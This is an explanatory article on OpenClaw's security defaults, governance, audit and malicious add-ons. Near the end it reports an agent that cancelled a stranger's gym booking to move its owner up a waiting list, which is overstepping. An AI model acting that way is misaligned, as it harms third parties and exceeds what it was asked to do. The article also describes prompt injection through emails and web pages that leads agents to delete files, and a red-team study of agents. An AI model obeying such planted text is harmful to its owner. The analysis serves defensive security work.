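To handle the volume of complaints, the maintainers wrote down what they considered a vulnerability. Their OpenClaw security guide from the spring calls running commands without approval "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". It lists other complaints they usually close without action unless someone shows that an attacker can get past a real barrier, such as a login or a sandbox.

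This makes the rejection figures hard to interpret. If an owner leaves the sandbox off, an attacker has no sandbox to bypass, so a report about the consequences of that default is likely to count as invalid. Anyscale's argument that Ray belongs on a trusted network had the same effect on reports about Ray.

The guide also rejects reports that rely only on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in text that it will read. The one-trusted-person argument is weakest here, because an agent with a single trusted owner still reads emails and web pages that strangers wrote. If one of them contains instructions to delete files and the model follows them, by default the agent doesn't ask the owner to confirm and isn't confined to a container.

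OpenClaw's developers label text from the web as untrusted before passing it to the model, but they concede in the *v2026.8.1* release notes that "the model can still be influenced by hostile material it reads".

### The Agents of Chaos experiment

Steinberger also used his post to answer *Agents of Chaos*, a paper that attracted wide attention in February 2026. Twenty researchers had attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He objected that they had disabled guardrails, used no sandbox, and given the agents administrator rights and broad access to commands, then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". The researchers later added a short acknowledgement that the guardrails had been disabled.

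His objection is only partly right. A normal installation does not give the agent administrator rights, and its default rules on senders would have kept many strangers out. But it runs without a sandbox, and by April it also let the agent run commands without approval. The experiment resembled the default setup on those two points.

### Who sets the defaults

Steinberger used to make every release himself. By the spring of 2026, he shared that work with an employee of the new OpenClaw Foundation. A large group of maintainers, most of whom had other jobs, reviewed changes and security reports. In mid-February, AISLE had counted 3,400 open pull requests.

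Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who had exposed flaws in OpenClaw, became the project's security adviser within weeks, according to the blog jcmunera. The project also began using VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check its add-ons.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, where he runs a team called Claw Labs. The foundation is a non-profit with full-time staff, according to the OpenClaw blog. Several companies support the project:

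- OpenAI provides access to its models and a tool for finding security flaws.
- NVIDIA has contributed engineers and worked on OpenShell, one of the systems that can run OpenClaw's sandbox.
- Tencent pays for full-time maintainers who work on security, stability and the add-on marketplace.
- Microsoft and GitHub have helped through a fund for securing open-source software.

Outsiders can't easily tell who decides on a default. The developers who kept YOLO as the default wrote as "we" and did not say who made the decision or describe a vote. PyTorch, by contrast, publishes a list of the maintainers who can decide such questions.

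The supporters seem to have influenced which protections the project built. Steinberger wrote that Atlassian and other business partners had pushed for better auditing, user separation and password handling. He added that most of the hardening addressed threats to shared installations that "most users never hit". People who run OpenClaw alone on a laptop have no comparable representative, and they are the most likely to keep the default settings.

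### Version 2.0

On 31 August 2026 the project announced OpenClaw 2.0, also numbered 2026.8.1. TechSpot reported that 933 people had contributed, 569 of them for the first time. The release included more than 16,000 pull requests, about half of the total the project had ever accepted. It began as an attempt to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) also lists changes to security and to how people share agents.

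The release let owners give each conversation read-only, guarded, workspace or full access. Existing conversations without a chosen level kept their previous setting. The release also made OpenClaw show the permissions an external plugin requests when someone installs it, and prompt again if an update needs more. Plugins that come with OpenClaw skip this step, and older plugins that were already enabled keep their access.

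OpenClaw now also prepares code from outside contributors in a sandbox, and an administrator can require sandboxes for guests. Each guest gets a separate sandbox, with read-only access at most to the working folder. According to the release notes, "Direct execution remains the default" for everyone else.

These choices follow from the idea that an agent has one trusted owner. The maintainers use a sandbox when they distrust the person giving the instructions, but not when a trusted person's agent reads untrustworthy content.

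ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) summarises a critical article in The Register, a technology news site. The critics objected that the sandbox for untrusted code is off by default and that a new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them on disk. The release notes confirm that these secrets are not encrypted, so anyone who can read OpenClaw's files on the computer can read them.

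According to the same summary, the new installer postpones complicated settings so that people can start talking to the agent sooner. This makes the defaults matter more, because a beginner who has not yet seen the sandbox setting will be using the agent without a sandbox.

A later release loosened one default. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, conversations outside a sandbox can now work with the same agent's other conversations unless the owner restricts them. People who share an agent have to find the setting that restricts this if they want to keep their conversations apart.

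### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026 OpenClaw published the results of an audit by Trail of Bits, the security company that had earlier examined safetensors. OpenAI sponsored the audit through Patch the Planet, a programme that pairs security engineers and AI models with open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the programme's first week, engineers found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 pull requests across 19 projects.

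ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises the project's own account. The auditors used AI tools to search for flaws, and human experts reviewed the results. They confirmed 24 vulnerabilities:

| Severity | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 16 |
| Low | 6 |

Most of the recurring problems concerned permissions. For example, a restriction could get lost when one request led to several steps, or an agent could keep access during a long task after its owner had withdrawn it. In other cases, OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on another. The maintainers had fixed everything that needed action by version 2.0 and a parallel long-term release.

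Repairing these code faults did not change the main defaults. Version 2.0 included the repairs but still shipped with the sandbox off. The audit's terms may partly explain this. OpenAI says that work on each project begins in consultation with its maintainers, and OpenClaw's maintainers had already classified running without a sandbox by default as intended behaviour.

The security company CertiK examined a wider range of risks in its *2026 OpenClaw安全报告* (2026), which covers data up to March 2026. According to a copy of the report, poor configuration, including disabled sandboxes, posed risks at least as great as bugs in the code. CertiK advised users to enable the sandbox and told people without technical knowledge to wait before using OpenClaw. If CertiK is right, fixing every bug would still leave much of the danger in place.

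OpenAI also employs the project's founder, so it had an interest in a favorable result. The 24 confirmed flaws suggest that the auditors were thorough anyway. The sponsorship would matter more if someone treated the audit as approval of OpenClaw's defaults.

### Convenience and the harm so far

Malicious add-ons are the best-documented danger. UNU reports that 12% of community add-ons on ClawHub, the project's marketplace, contained malicious code in early 2026. In June, months after VirusTotal scanning began, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more, including two that stole data from Macs.

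From March 2026, OpenClaw blocked the installation of such add-ons by default if its code scan failed or found a critical problem, according to the release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.3.31*. NVIDIA and Tencent have since added their own scanners to the marketplace.

Scanners also flag harmless add-ons. In about a month in the spring, the team closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub, and around 460 were appeals over add-ons that the automated system had wrongly flagged as suspicious. A sandbox would complement the scanners because it can limit what a malicious add-on reaches even when no scanner recognises it, provided the agent runs the add-on's code inside the sandbox.

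Nobody has measured how much harm a sandbox would have prevented across all of OpenClaw's users. The number of malicious add-ons does not show how many people installed them, and users who lose data may not know that the agent caused the loss.

A sandbox is less helpful when an agent misuses access that it needs for its task. In August 2026 an Australian man asked OpenClaw to get him into a morning gym class. In a message reproduced in Simon Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026), the agent reported that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved its owner up from fourth place to third.

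The agent could do this without damaging any files on its owner's computer. OpenClaw's default container would have blocked the cancellation, but only by cutting off the network, which would also have blocked the booking. A reviewer or an attentive owner could have refused the cancellation and let the rest of the task continue, but the person who lost a place had no say in either setting.

The case for changing the approval default is therefore stronger than the case for turning on the current sandbox. Automatic review would let the assistant keep its access to files and the network, and the developers already recommend it for coding agents.
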